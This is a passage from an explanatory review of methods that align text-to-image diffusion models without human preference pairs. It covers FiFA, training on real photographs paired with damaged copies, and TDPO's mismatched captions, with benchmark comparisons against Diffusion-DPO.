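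FiFA reduces computation but not human labelling. People had already judged the whole dataset before FiFA selected from it, and PickScore had learned from their choices. In principle, a team could apply the same formula to unlabelled pairs, since the margin doesn't depend on which image a person chose, and then ask people to judge only 5,000. That would still require a good reward model, which can usually predict people's choices when the margin is large. Labelling the pairs that are clear enough for efficient fine-tuning would therefore often reveal little new about people's taste.

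### Real photographs instead of preference pairs

Some recent methods don't need people to compare images. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) starts from professional photographs. A program finds the most prominent part of each photograph, and an older image model redraws it, usually badly. The original and the damaged copy form a pair, with the original as the winner. This winner is a real photograph, whereas the winner of a Pick-a-Pic pair may just be the less flawed of two bad pictures.

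Training has two stages. The first makes real photographs more probable relative to the model's own images, and the second applies Diffusion-DPO to 512 of the constructed pairs. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the two stages together raised PickScore from 20.65 to 21.04, almost the same as the 21.03 that Diffusion-DPO reached with 851,000 human-labeled pairs. On HPSv3, a newer preference scorer, the two-stage model scored 7.33, compared with 6.80 for Diffusion-DPO. The first stage alone raised PickScore to 20.87 and the second alone to 20.74, so the real photographs contributed at least as much as the pairs.

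Eighteen people also compared images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The majority preferred the new model to Diffusion-DPO on 9 of 15 anime prompts and 10 of 15 concept art prompts. This is encouraging for a model trained on photographs, but with so few prompts the lead could be due to chance.

The method still relies indirectly on human judgement. Photography platforms had already selected the pictures for quality, and Chen and colleagues used PickScore, a reward model trained on human choices, to reduce about 25,000 photographs to the final 512. Without the filtering steps, the method's PickScore was only 20.88, though its HPSv3 score of 6.91 was still slightly above Diffusion-DPO's. The method therefore depends only partly on PickScore.

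### Mismatched captions

Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, keep the image the same and change its caption. A language model might change "three trees" to "five trees", or move an object from inside a building to outside. Their method, TDPO, uses the DPO loss with two captions in place of two images, training the model to assign the image a higher probability with the correct caption than with the false one. Lee and colleagues had used false prompts in a similar way to train a reward model, but TDPO uses them to train the diffusion model directly.

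TDPO's images beat those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 83.3% of the HPSv2 test prompts according to PickScore, and on 82.3% according to ImageReward. Most of this improvement came from an earlier stage, training on a large set of captioned images from DALL·E 3, a stronger generator. After that stage alone, the model won 76.3% and 76.0% of the comparisons. Training with mismatched captions then added about six or seven percentage points.

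Cheng Xian and colleagues also trained on Pick-a-Pic images to compare TDPO with Diffusion-DPO. On Pick-a-Pic's test prompts, TDPO's win rate over the original model was higher than Diffusion-DPO's when measured by ImageReward (75.8% against 63.6%), but slightly lower when measured by PickScore (70.6% against 71.6%). TDPO's false captions required no human labels, but for this test it trained only on the image users had preferred in each pair, so it still benefited from their judgements.
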